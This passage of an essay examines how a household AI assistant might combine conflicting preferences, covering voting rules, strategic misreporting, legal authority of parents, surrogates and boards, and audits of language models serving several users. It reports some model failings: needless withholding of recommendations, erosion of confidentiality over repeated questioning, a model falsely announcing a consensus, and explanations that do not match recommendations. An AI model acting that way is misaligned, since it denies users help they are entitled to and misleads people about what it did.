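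Setting a minimum rating is a compromise between helping the worst-off and maximising the total. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive methods of this kind, which maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. In the summer example, the sailing camp wins with a minimum of 2, the day camp wins with 3 or 4, and the grandparents are the only option left with 5. Because the minimum affects which option wins, the parents can't leave it to the designer as a technical detail.

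### Vetoes, lotteries and equal shares

If each member strikes out one option, at least one always remains when there are more options than members. A veto, by contrast, usually lets any member stop the machine from acting. If each parent may block anything they rate below 5, Daniel blocks both camps and the child goes to the grandparents. If the threshold is 6, every option is blocked and the child stays at home, an outcome neither parent has rated.

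Some machine ethicists hold that a machine should not act by itself when people disagree about the right action. Others reply, as Tolmeijer and colleagues note in their survey, that not acting is also a moral choice. Requiring agreement in effect gives each person a veto, which favours whoever prefers the default, so the rule is safest where doing nothing causes little harm.

A lottery, which theorists call random dictatorship, picks one member at random and follows that person's preferences. Each parent has an equal chance of being picked, and neither has to compare their feelings with the other's. But the lottery can miss a good compromise. Over many such choices, Ruth's ratings would average 7.5 and Daniel's 3.5. If Ruth rated the day camp 8 instead of 7, both parents would prefer it to the lottery, but the lottery would still never select it.

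Feffer and colleagues add that critics think the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person it picks, which seems wrong for momentous decisions. They also note that people may trust their colleagues' preferences more than a random stranger's. This last worry is weaker in a family, where the others know the person picked, but few parents would accept a lottery over whether the house calls the police.

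Families that face several questions can also let different members get their way on different questions. Ozaki and colleagues cite Botan and colleagues (2021) for applying judgment aggregation to this kind of moral disagreement. Botan and colleagues' egalitarian version considers how far the result departs from each member's judgments. One principle makes the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible, and another minimizes the gap between the most and least satisfied members.

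Suppose a house must decide four unrelated yes-or-no questions about monitoring a teenager. Both parents say yes to all four and the teenager says no. Under majority voting, the parents get their way on all four. Under either egalitarian principle, the house decides yes on two and no on two, so each person gets their way twice.

This is attractive if the questions matter about equally. If one is about a camera in the teenager's bedroom and another about a doorbell, winning the same number of questions does not give each member an equal share, and the principles do not determine which two questions the teenager should win. Minimising the gap can also have perverse results when used alone. If all three agreed on every question, a house that always did the opposite of what they wanted would leave no gap.

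### Misreporting

All these comparisons assume that people report their views honestly. Under each of the three main rules, either Ruth or Daniel can get a better result by lying.

If the ratings are added up, Daniel can exaggerate by rating the sailing camp 0 and the grandparents 10. The totals become 10 for the sailing camp, 15 for the grandparents and 11 for the day camp, so he gets his first choice. If Ruth responds by exaggerating too, rating the sailing camp 10 and everything else 0, the sailing camp and the grandparents tie at 10, and the day camp, which was the compromise, loses with 4.

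If the assistant maximises the minimum rating, Ruth can claim that she would hate a stay with the grandparents and rate it 0. The day camp then wins, and she truly rates it 7, compared with 5 for the grandparents. If the assistant maximises the product of the ratings, Daniel only needs to lower his rating of the day camp from 4 to 3. Its product falls to 21, and the grandparents win with 25.

A parent can also manipulate the list of options. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count is sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose the assistant uses it to choose between phone limits of 9 pm, which Ruth prefers, and 10 pm, which Daniel prefers. The two options tie with one point each. Ruth then proposes 8.55 pm as a third option and ranks it between the other two, while Daniel honestly ranks it last. Now 9 pm has 3 points, 10 pm has 2 and 8.55 pm has 1, so Ruth gets the limit she wanted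 by adding an option that neither parent ranks first. A designer who uses this rule should control who may add options, or merge those that are nearly the same.

Feffer and colleagues show that a majority can gain even more by misreporting when the machine averages profiles. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly where the majority wants. In the family where the teenager counts for a third, if the teenager reports an arrow at right angles to the parents' true one, the parents can report an arrow 30 degrees to the other side of their true one. The average then points in the same direction as the parents' true arrow, so the machine settles every dispute in their favour.

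The teenager can respond, and so can the parents. If they settle at a pure-strategy equilibrium, a pair of fixed reports that neither side can improve on by changing its own, the parents always get their way. For a one-third minority, such an equilibrium exists if the two sides' true views are less than 150 degrees apart, but not if the disagreement is wider. The parents don't have to conspire, since each would independently choose the same report if they knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

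The proof covers a minority of less than half, so it doesn't apply to two parents with equal weight. It also assumes that people understand the system well enough to exploit it. This is more plausible for a company with a legal department than for a teenager, and if the manufacturer is a stakeholder in the house, it could be the one misreporting.

Taking the median of the members' weights for each feature, instead of the average, removes any one person's incentive to lie. But in Feffer and colleagues' two-group model, the majority then wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. A lottery also removes the incentive to lie, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and then they want it to be accurate. It gives the minority its proportional share too.

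A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying, and Wojtowicz and colleagues explain what all such methods have in common. They summarise a machine's behaviour by its impact, a list of numbers showing how far its decisions favour each feature on average. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of features, their welfare is found by multiplying each number by the person's weight for that feature and adding the results. A method is then strategyproof exactly when it works as if each person received their favourite from a menu of possible impacts, where the menu may depend on the other members' reports but not on the person's own.

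One method that satisfies this condition is to vote separately on each choice between two options. Each member's model votes for the option that member prefers. Because the system counts only votes, exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect, but the method also cannot respond to strong feelings like the teenager's in the marijuana example. With three or more options, these pairwise votes could bring back the cycles that can occur in majority voting.

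Another method is to pick one member by lottery and follow that person's preferences throughout. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give every member the same expected welfare as the lottery, to any desired accuracy, without letting one member's views govern every decision. This removes some of the arbitrariness, though individual decisions may still involve chance.

These results concern people who report their preferences directly. Real systems have to estimate preferences from answers, which gives people other ways to cheat. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, also from 2026, on annotators who manipulate the comparisons used to train chatbots. That work proposes combining separately fitted models by a median, which is approximately strategyproof. Cai and colleagues list other recent studies that look for ways to weight people's reports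 so that people do best by being honest.

No voting method solves the problem completely. Feffer and colleagues cite a proof by the economist Richard Zeckhauser that, if people vote in their own interest, no system can guarantee a result that is both Pareto optimal and not dictatorial. They recommend designing better rules and also giving people ways to discuss their disagreements. Discussion has an added advantage in a household, because people who live together can often tell when someone is exaggerating.

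### Voting by family

Many systems serve several groups at once. Suppose three families of three share a building with an automated entrance. They must choose between a system that records visitors (X) and one that doesn't (Y).

| | Members for X | Members for Y | Family's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First family | 2 | 1 | X |
| Second family | 2 | 1 | X |
| Third family | 0 | 3 | Y |
| Total | 4 | 5 | X, by two families to one |

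Two-stage aggregation combines views inside each group first and then combines the groups' results. Under this rule, the entrance records visitors although five of the nine residents don't want it to, because the narrow majorities in the first two families count as much as the unanimous vote in the third.

The winning side can be an even smaller share with more and larger groups. With five families of five, X can win with three supporters in each of three families, which is 9 people out of 25, or 36 per cent. With 11 groups of 11, 36 people out of 121 are enough, or just under 30 per cent. As the number and size of the groups grow, the smallest winning share approaches a quarter.

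Weighting the families by size doesn't help in the table, because they are all the same size. It does help when a large family faces small ones. Suppose two people who live alone want X and a family of five unanimously wants Y. X wins two to one if each household has one vote, but Y wins five to two if votes are weighted by household size. The same weights give the wrong answer if the family of five is split three to two for Y, because the family still casts all five votes for Y although four of the seven residents want X.

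A household's share of the votes is also different from its power to affect the outcome. Suppose households of four, three and two people have votes in proportion to their size, and a majority wins. Any two households can outvote the third, so the smallest has as much power as the largest. If the households have five, two and two people instead, the largest wins every vote and the other two have no power.

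If everyone voted at random, weighting each family's vote by the square root of its size would come closer to giving people equal power than weighting it in proportion to size. A person in a family of three would decide the family's vote half the time, when the other two disagreed. The chance would be three-eighths in a family of five and about 27 per cent in a family of nine. It falls more slowly than family size rises, so proportional weights tend to favour members of large families. But relatives don't vote at random, and if a family nearly always agrees, weighting it by its full size is more reasonable.

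The problem in the table disappears if each family reports its vote count as well as its verdict, and Y wins by five to four. Other rules work the same way. Adding the family totals gives the same result as adding all the members' ratings, and multiplying the family products gives the same result as multiplying everyone's gains. The lowest of the family minimums is the lowest rating overall, and a veto inside one family can block the final decision. A designer can therefore use two stages for convenience without changing the result, as long as both stages use the same rule and the families pass on the information it needs.

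If each family reports its average rating and the system weights those averages equally, each person in a small family counts for more than each person in a large one. The designer may intend this, for instance so that a family counts no more than the manufacturer or the law. The WeBuildAI project faced a similar question because its participants included three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers. With one equal vote each, the recipients would have more than a third of the total and the employees about an eighth, because of how many from each group took part. Designers can give each group a fixed weight instead, but they then have to justify the weights.

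### Splitting and joining groups

If every stakeholder has one vote, a group can gain influence by registering as several. Suppose a smart home must decide whether to send recordings to its manufacturer. The family and the law oppose it and the manufacturer supports it, so the proposal loses two to one. If the manufacturer's legal, safety and product departments each become a stakeholder, the proposal wins three to two without anyone changing their mind.

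*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* lists false-name-proofness, or protection against voting several times, among the properties an ethical decision system needs. This is separate from protection against lying, since each of the three departments may report its real preferences.

The rules differ in how easily a group can exploit them in this way. If Daniel registered three times in the summer example, the sums would be 16 for the sailing camp, 20 for the grandparents and 19 for the day camp. These are the same totals as when he used a scale up to 30, and he would get his first choice. The extra registrations would also increase his chances in a lottery. But they wouldn't change the lowest rating of each option, and repeating his vetoes would give him no extra power.

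Giving each group a fixed total weight is a more general solution. If the manufacturer has one vote to divide among its departments, it gains nothing by splitting, whether the rule is a sum or a lottery. The system must then record which stakeholders belong to the same group, even if it models them separately.

This record could be used unfairly against people who have good reason to separate. A teenager's request for their own model may look like the family's attempt to get an extra vote. If the family keeps its total weight and divides it among the members, the teenager can have a separate voice without reducing the influence of the manufacturer or the law. Parents who divorce have a stronger claim to two full votes in a shared building, because they now have two homes and different interests in how the entrance works.

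People can also gain power by agreeing to vote together. Suppose that in a family of three, Ruth and Daniel always settle their differences before the family votes, and Ruth has the final word between them. If Ruth wants a camera and Daniel and the teenager oppose it, the family would reject it two to one if everyone voted by their own opinion. But if Daniel votes with Ruth as agreed, the family approves it two to one. The agreement gives Ruth control of every family decision, even though each person still has one vote. An assistant that models each member separately could detect that Daniel's vote differs from his opinion. Whether it should then count his opinion or his agreement with Ruth depends on what authority that agreement has.

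## Who may speak for a divided family or institution

Daniel's agreement to vote with Ruth may bind him, but their ratings don't show whether it does. A rule of authority can settle this. It determines whose decision counts, on which matters, and what happens in a deadlock. An authorised representative is a person or body that law, role or agreement entitles to decide for the group. A machine that follows such a rule doesn't need to compare Ruth's feelings with Daniel's, but it must identify who has authority over the question. Courts, hospitals and companies have long had to act for divided groups, and their procedures can be turned into steps that a machine can follow.

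### Parents who share responsibility

In England and Wales, the Children Act 1989 gives parents "parental responsibility", meaning all the legal powers and duties of a parent. Married parents both have it from the child's birth. An unmarried mother has it automatically, but an unmarried father has to acquire it, for instance by registering as the father or getting a court order. A machine therefore can't determine who has parental responsibility from who lives in the house.

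Section 2(7) lets each person with parental responsibility act alone, unless another law requires more than one person's consent. They can't transfer that responsibility, but they can arrange for someone else to exercise it on their behalf. A babysitter without parental responsibility may still do whatever is reasonable to protect the child.

The courts have added exceptions. In *Re J (Child)* (1999), a father wanted his five-year-old son circumcised and the mother objected. The Court of Appeal held that section 2(7) did not allow him to arrange it alone, because the operation is important and irreversible. One judge described a "small group of important decisions", including sterilisation and changing a child's surname, that need either the parents' agreement or a court's approval. The trial judge had accepted that the mother agreed to circumcision while pregnant, but still refused the father's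 request. A machine should not treat an old agreement in its records as settling such a question either.

Other decisions fall between these extremes. Stowe Family Law (2019) reproduces a judge's list for separated parents, which lets a parent decide alone on the child's activities but requires them to inform the other parent of emergency medical treatment. A similar list in Bishop & Sewell's *What does parental responsibility really mean* (2017) requires parents to consult each other when choosing a school. According to Child Law Advice's *Parental responsibility*, the parent who has the child at the time makes the day-to-day decisions. That rule helps when parents live apart, but is less helpful for Ruth and Daniel, who live together.

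If parents can't agree, either can apply to a court under Part II of the Act. A specific issue order settles a particular question, and a prohibited steps order forbids a particular step unless the court consents. The court must put the child's welfare first, so it doesn't look for a compromise between the parents' wishes.

A machine could follow a similar procedure:

1. Check whether a court order or another law already settles the question.
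2. Establish who has parental responsibility.
3. Decide whether one parent may act alone, must inform the other, or needs the other's agreement.
4. If one parent may act alone, follow that parent's instruction and give any notice required.
5. If the decision needs both parents and they disagree, change nothing and refer them to a mediator or a court.

Classifying the decision is the hardest step, because the Act contains no list and the judge's list is incomplete. The procedure also fails to stop the parents from undoing each other's decisions. If Ruth may set the phone limit to 9 pm on her own, Daniel may change it to 11 pm a minute later. A designer could treat the first reversal as a disagreement and freeze the limit until the parents talk, but would then have to choose between 9 pm and 11 pm.

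One way to break such deadlocks is to rank the parents in advance, as a selection norm does in the Jiminy advisor. A family court judge did something similar in a case that reached the Court of Appeal as *Re T-D (Children)* (2024). The separated parents had equal time with their children, aged nine and five. The judge gave the father the final say on schooling, therapy and dealings with social workers and doctors, once he had consulted the mother. The judge had found her controlling and did not trust her to put the children first in disputes with the father.

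The Court of Appeal agreed that strong measures were needed but overturned this one. The choice of schools was ready for a decision, so the judge should have made it himself. The order was also vague, and the mother could still challenge each of the father's decisions in court. Courts had previously taken whole areas of decision-making from a parent only in extreme cases, such as that of a father imprisoned for raping the mother. The court also quoted the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, as objecting that a court can hardly know in advance that one parent's decision will be best.

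Ruth and Daniel can still agree that one of them will make the health decisions, and they can end the arrangement when they like. A software company that gives the final say to whoever opened the account has much less justification than the judge had, because he had heard five days of evidence.

### Relatives who decide for a patient

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (1993) is a model law for US states that covers adults who can't make their own medical decisions. If the patient has no available agent or guardian and has not named a surrogate, relatives may decide in a fixed order of classes: the spouse, then adult children, parents, and adult siblings. Any member of the class may act as surrogate, but must promptly tell the other listed relatives. The surrogate must follow the patient's known wishes or, if these are unknown, act in the patient's best interest,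 taking the patient's values into account.

If members of a class disagree, the doctor follows the majority of those who have given their views. If they are evenly divided, that class and every class below it lose their authority. If two daughters disagree, for example, the decision does not pass to their uncle, and a court may have to make it.

The *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* changed the procedure for ties. Suppose a woman with dementia has no spouse, and her three adult children must decide whether she should enter a nursing home. One says yes, one says no and the third has not replied. Under the 1993 Act, all three are disqualified. Under the 2023 Act, the health professional must make a reasonable effort to reach the third child, whose answer settles the matter. If the children are still tied, the state's other laws on patients who lack capacity apply.

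The revision also puts adult children and parents in the same class. Suppose two of the children favour the nursing home, while the third child and the mother's father oppose it. The children would approve the nursing home by two to one under the 1993 Act, but the class would be split two to two under the 2023 Act. The revision can therefore create ties as well as resolve them.

Someone the patient has informally chosen now comes first, and a spouse loses priority once either partner has filed for divorce. The list also includes partners who live together, grandchildren and some stepchildren. Patients can reject a particular surrogate, with or without words, even when they can no longer make medical decisions. If the mother with dementia clearly shows that she does not want one of her children to decide for her, that child is excluded.

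States have adopted different versions. Delaware's law, as FindLaw publishes it, follows the 2023 procedure closely. The Utah Legislature's *Title 75A Chapter 9 Section 112* requires the surrogate, not the health professional, to contact the remaining relatives. This saves the professional work, but a surrogate has little reason to try hard to reach a brother who is likely to disagree. The *Maine Revised Statutes* keep the 1993 rule for ties and let the health professional refer the relatives to a neutral third party or a court.

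A machine that adapted the 2023 procedure would take these steps:

1. Follow the patient's own instructions, or the person the patient chose.
2. Otherwise, find the highest class with an available member, leaving out anyone the patient has rejected.
3. Follow the majority of those who have given their views.
4. If there is a tie, ask the members who have not answered.
5. If the tie remains, stop and refer the decision to whoever the law appoints.

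When relatives decide by majority vote, three of them can each choose a different option and leave no majority. The relatives are supposed to report what the patient would want, so a machine should ask "What would your mother choose?" and not "What do you prefer?" A few states let doctors choose the surrogate who decides for the patient. The Uniform Law Commission did not allow this because a doctor could pick a relative who agreed with the doctor, although surrogates are meant to be a check on health professionals. For the same reason, a manufacturer should not decide which member speaks for a family.

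### The child's right to be heard

The American acts generally exclude minors, and section 2(7) covers only people with parental responsibility. The teenager therefore needs a separate rule, and the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child offers one. Article 5 requires states to respect parents' right and duty to guide their child in a way that fits the child's evolving capacities. Article 12 gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them. These views must receive due weight according to the child's age and maturity, but the child does not have a veto.

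English law has a similar rule for court disputes. When someone opposes a specific issue or prohibited steps order, the court must consider the child's wishes and feelings in light of "his age and understanding". A child can also apply for an order with the court's permission, which the court may give only if the child understands enough to make the application. Once the child is 16, courts make new orders of this kind only in exceptional cases. A machine that refers every deadlock to a court would therefore be unable to do so in most cases for the last two years before the child becomes an adult.

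A home assistant could apply Article 12 by asking the teenager privately before it acts and making sure that whoever decides has considered the answer. This might have helped in the marijuana case, where the house needed to find out whether the teenager was smoking to relieve pain. The answer may include something the teenager does not want a parent to know, so the assistant should ask what it may pass on. In an emergency such as a carbon monoxide leak, it should act first.

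### Boards, delegates and recorded dissent

A company's organs are the bodies with authority to act for it, such as the board of directors and the shareholders' meeting. Under the model articles that apply by default to British private companies limited by shares, the directors manage the business and generally decide by majority. If the votes are tied, the chair normally has a casting vote. The directors can delegate powers to a person or committee and later revoke the delegation, and the shareholders can overrule the directors by special resolution.

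Suppose the smart home manufacturer's legal department wants the house to alert the police about marijuana, but its privacy team does not. The machine should check whether the board has delegated this decision to either of them, and whether that delegation is still in force, rather than average their views. If the board has delegated it to neither, the machine should refer the question to the board.

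Under the Model Business Corporation Act, which many American states have followed, directors who attend a meeting count as having agreed to its decisions unless they object in one of several ways, such as having their dissent entered in the minutes. A recorded dissent shows who opposed the decision but doesn't change it. If a director's recorded objection was that the smoke sensor makes mistakes, and the sensor later mistakes incense for marijuana, the machine could ask the board to reconsider.

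### One family under five procedures

Suppose Ruth wants the assistant to share their 15-year-old's location with her and to accept a place at a new school, and Daniel and the teenager object to both. The designer treats location sharing as an everyday matter that either parent may decide alone, and the choice of school as one that needs both parents' agreement. The table applies the procedures for patients and companies by analogy, since those procedures don't govern parents.

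| Procedure | Location sharing | New school |
|---|---|---|
| Each parent may act alone, as under section 2(7) | Follows whichever parent gave the last instruction | Waits for agreement or a court |
| Majority of parents, with the 1993 rule for ties | Parents lose authority; a court may decide | Parents lose authority; a court may decide |
| Majority of parents, with the 2023 rule for ties | Asks anyone else with parental responsibility, then follows other law | Same |
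| Company board, with Ruth as chair | Shares it and records Daniel's dissent | Accepts and records Daniel's dissent |
| Majority vote including the teenager | Does not share it | Declines |

Hearing the teenager before using any of the first four procedures would change these results only if the teenager persuaded a parent. It would probably matter in court, where the teenager's views are part of the evidence.

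Several of the procedures require the assistant to wait. If the school's offer expires on Friday, waiting gives Daniel what he wants. The *Children Act 1989* requires courts to assume that delay is likely to harm the child's welfare. The assistant should therefore tell both parents about the deadline and, if possible, ask the school for more time.

### Parental controls and household robots

Some AI products already give parents authority over a teenager's account. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. At launch, either a parent or a teenager could invite the other to link accounts, and the other had to accept. The parent could then set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and turn off features such as voice mode and image generation, but could not ordinarily read the teenager's conversations. If human reviewers saw signs of acute distress, OpenAI would alert the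 parent, unless the parent had opted out.

These controls relied on an accepted invitation, which does not prove parental responsibility. The launch announcement described a link between a parent and a teenager, but no procedure for two parents who want different settings. If only Ruth has linked her account, her settings apply and Daniel has no say. If both could change the settings, the controls would need a rule for conflicting instructions. The alerts raise a more serious problem, because the parent who receives them may be the cause of the teenager's distress.

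A teenager who objected could refuse the link or end it later, although OpenAI would tell the parent if the teenager ended it. This goes further than Article 12, which does not let a child end a parent's supervision. But a teenager who accepts the link and objects to only one setting has to persuade the parent or end the link. An option to send the objection to both parents would be closer to a right to be heard.

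Household robots have the opposite problem, since children may ignore a machine with no authority of its own. For *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) placed a robot in eight homes for about four days each, where it gave 77 reminders about things such as homework and bedtime. Parents liked having something neutral give the reminders, but the robot could not enforce them. One child explained that the robot wouldn't hit him, "unless it tells my parents." Another boy may have avoided its screen-time reminders by taking his iPad upstairs.

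Xu and colleagues suggest involving parents to make reminders more effective, but warn that this could change the roles of parent and robot and create privacy problems within the family. One mother, arguing with her son about helping with dinner, asked the robot to comment on family cooperation, and it gave a short speech in favour. In another home, the robot mistook a daughter for her mother and gave her the mother's reminder. The same mistake in a system that takes orders could give a child a parent's authority. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study underrepresents children's voices, so it offers limited evidence of how children see such authority.

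### Domination

A rule about who has authority can make domination look legitimate. If a controlling parent sets up the assistant, receives the alerts and gives all the instructions, the records will show no disagreement. In *Re T-D*, the trial judge found that the father had long been the victim of the mother's controlling behaviour, even though both parents had parental responsibility and therefore equal legal authority.

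The usual safeguards are to limit what each person may decide, notify the others and let them challenge the decision. These can help, but notification can be dangerous. The Court of Appeal describes a case in which a father was serving a life sentence for driving a car into the family home and setting fire to it while the mother and children were inside. The court declared that the mother did not have to inform or consult him about the children. An assistant that automatically told both parents about a medical appointment might reveal where the family was living. It therefore has to check for court orders before notifying anyone and give members a private way to object.

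Authority rules at least show who holds power, which a model fitted to a couple's joint choices does not. If the assistant records that Ruth decided and Daniel was not asked, he or a court can challenge the arrangement.

### Inaccurate representatives

Even honest representatives may also be wrong about the people they represent. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

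If two children are each right 68 per cent of the time about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in about 44 per cent of cases. The 1993 rule would disqualify them each time. With three children, the majority would be right about 76 per cent of the time, which somewhat supports voting within a class. The real improvement is probably smaller, because siblings are likely to share misconceptions about their mother.

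These figures weaken the claim that a surrogate expresses what the patient would want, but people may care about more than accuracy when they choose a representative. The Uniform Law Commission cites research showing that most Americans choose close relatives, most often a spouse, to make medical decisions for them. Someone may prefer a husband who sometimes guesses wrong to a stranger or a computer that guesses slightly better. If the patient has left clear instructions, the surrogate must follow them and has less need to guess.

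The figures also don't apply directly to parents or boards. Ruth's authority over her child doesn't depend on predicting what the child wants, and a board can set company policy without guessing what the employees think. Accuracy matters when a representative claims to report someone else's view, as when Ruth tells the assistant, "We've decided on the new school." Her authority to act alone on everyday matters doesn't make that statement true. This decision needs both parents, so the assistant should ask Daniel before accepting the place.

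## How current AI assistants handle users who disagree

Assistants built on current language models seldom stop to ask before making a recommendation for users who disagree. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) audited three such models on requests where two people wanted different things and one recommendation had to serve both. When the request left open who should decide how to weigh the two people's preferences, the models nearly always picked an option at once.

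### Who chooses the rule

Each test gave a model two users' ratings of five options. Du applied two rules to 2,000 sets of ratings and grouped the sets by the result. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest. The rules pick different options in 1,200 sets. In 400 sets both users have the same favourite, and in the other 400 their favourites differ but the rules still agree. Half of the sets use random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The rest use ratings from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, from which Du paired people who had rated at least five of the same films.

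Every model received every set under three instructions, for a total of 18,000 responses. In the first, the user simply asks for a joint recommendation. In the second, the user tells the model not to decide how to trade off the preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches lead to different options. In the third, the user lets the model choose an approach and asks for a short explanation. The table shows how often each model gave a single recommendation.

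| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules disagree, nobody said who chooses | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Rules disagree, user keeps the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules disagree, user delegates the choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same favourite, user keeps the choice | 100% | 98.5% | 82.8% |
| Favourites differ but rules agree, user keeps the choice | 1.0% | 65.3% | 20.3% |

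When the rules conflicted and the user had kept the choice, the models explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose in at least 99.9 per cent of cases. Du calls this structured deferral. It is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because the models had been told to consult the user in exactly these cases. But it does mean that a family can get this behaviour by asking for it. It also leads to some needless questions. Qwen withheld a recommendation in about one in six of the cases where both users wanted the same thing. GPT's caution in the last row is easier to defend, because a third rule might have led to a different option.

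Users who delegate the choice can't know what they will get. With the random ratings, GPT chose the option with the highest sum in 79.2 per cent of the disputed cases, Claude in 52.8 and Qwen in 81.0. With the film ratings, the figures were 58.3, 40.5 and 86.0. Nearly all the other choices were the option with the highest minimum rating. The models made no mistakes in 1,500 trials where Du told them which rule to apply, so they had no trouble with the arithmetic. They don't seem to have a settled policy. In a separate check where nobody was assigned the choice, repeating an identical request changed the chosen option in 8.0 per cent of cases for GPT, 20.4 for Claude and 10.0 for Qwen.

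In one of Du's cases, the first user rates options A to E at 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second rates them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. Option C has the highest sum, 10, and option D has the highest minimum, 4. When the user delegated the choice, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. Two families with the same disagreement would therefore get different advice if they used different assistants.

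Du labels these ratings "You" and "Other", so a model that asks which approach to use asks only the user, who rates C at 1 and D at 4. If Ruth is the user, asking her which rule is fairer is almost the same as asking which option she wants. The assistant would have handed the decision back to the user, as instructed, without consulting Daniel.

The audit is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and it covers an artificial kind of disagreement, between two people with explicit numerical ratings in one exchange. It also assumes that both users' ratings are on the same scale. Du used an automated judge to classify the responses, though human checks of 270 of them agreed with it at least 98.5 per cent of the time. The options had no moral content, and the models might give more hesitant answers about whether to tell the police about a teenager's marijuana than about which film to choose.

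### Applying a rule and picking one

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) tested smaller models on larger groups in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*. They explained one of four rules to each model in plain words and asked it to apply the rule to an invented group's ratings. The groups had two, four or eight members and between 5 and 50 options. The four models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on local hardware without sending a family's ratings to a company's servers. The models' accuracy began to fall with more than 100 ratings. Worked examples in the prompt helped, and the layout of the ratings also mattered.

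A family of four choosing among ten options produces only 40 ratings, so this limit shouldn't be a problem for most households. Even so, there is little reason to have a language model add up the ratings, because an ordinary program can add any number of them without error. A language model is more useful for turning what people say into ratings, as long as each person can check the result.

In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), the same researchers, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, trained models to help choose the rule. They used 1,152 assessments in which people judged whether a recommendation was fair to a group and whether its members would be satisfied with it and agree on it. For a new group, the system applies six rules, predicts five such assessments of each result and recommends the option with the best average. In a study with 284 people, its recommendations scored highest on whether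 the group would agree.

The system learned from people who judged invented groups of five diners rather than their own groups. It therefore learned what outsiders expect a group to accept, which Ruth and Daniel may not accept. The designer must also decide whether the system should aim for fairness, satisfaction or agreement, and that choice can change the rule and therefore the result. The question of who decides remains unresolved, but it is now part of the system's design, where the family is less likely to notice it.

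A model's explanation of its reasoning may not help users see how it combined their conflicting preferences. Du cites earlier work by Waterschoot and colleagues in which language models received no rule for combining preferences. The models' recommendations resembled those that familiar rules would produce, but their explanations did not cleanly match the recommendations.

### Users with different authority

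Chat software usually presents a group to a language model as a single user. It typically has one slot for the user's words, and developers train models on conversations in that format. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on serving several people at once. They had to put everyone's messages in the single user slot, with a name attached to each, because the available interfaces had no separate roles for different users.

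The first task gave the assistant conflicting instructions from users at work, such as a chief executive telling it to halt a project while an engineer asked it to continue. Each user had an authority level from 1 to 10, and the assistant was supposed to follow the user with the higher level. Scores for choosing which requests to accept ranged from 14.8 out of 100 for the small Llama 3 8B to 97.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Conflict also made most models worse at carrying out the requests they should have followed. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86 per cent when the users' instructions were compatible to 62 per cent when they clashed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 94.2 to 86.8.

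In another test, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and stated that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three of the four models tested did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests that it partly relied on the titles. A home assistant that did the same might side with a parent on a matter the family had explicitly left to the teenager.

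In the second task, the assistant guarded confidential information, such as salaries, that only some users were allowed to see. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for protecting this information but only 60.4 for answering the people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.1 for answering them, but its score for protecting the information fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. In a family, a similar decline might let a parent who keeps asking learn what a teenager told the assistant in confidence.

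The evidence is mixed on whether a private conversation with the teenager, which seemed the obvious safeguard earlier, protects information better than a group one. GPT-5.2 leaked some of the information in 32 per cent of cases when only the person trying to extract it was present, but never when legitimate users were also in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with its protection weakening about three times as much when legitimate users were present. A designer would have to test the particular model.

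The third task was to arrange a meeting among people with different calendars. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1 per cent of the time. Some models stopped collecting answers too soon, and Llama 3 70B announced a consensus although one participant had stated a conflict. When Yang and colleagues let a single organiser who had all the calendars speak for everyone, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the four models they tested. The constraints were the same, so most of the difficulty had come from keeping track of separate people.

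This is good evidence for designers who prefer one representative per family. But an organiser can see the other participants' free hours on a calendar, while Ruth has to ask Daniel what his objections to a school are and then report his answer honestly.

Telling a model who has authority, as a family might after settling its rules, does not reliably help it handle users who disagree. Yang and colleagues gave four models a verified list of users with their authority levels and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the changes for the other two could be due to chance.

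They stress that they use a fixed hierarchy only for their test and do not recommend it. They argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy based on things like ownership, delegation or consent, and users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. They leave to future work how an assistant should combine preferences when no such policy exists, as is the case for two parents with equal standing.

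*Harness-MU* (2026) similarly gives each user a fixed profile that includes a rank in a strict hierarchy, and has the assistant maximise the users' satisfaction, weighted by authority. Fixed profiles make it harder for users to persuade the assistant to raise their rank, but they suit a project team better than a family, where a 15-year-old's authority should grow.

### Developers' published rules

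AI companies publish rankings of the parties their models serve. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, ranks Anthropic, operators (companies or people who build products on the model) and users in a similar way, though it gives users some protections that operators cannot remove.

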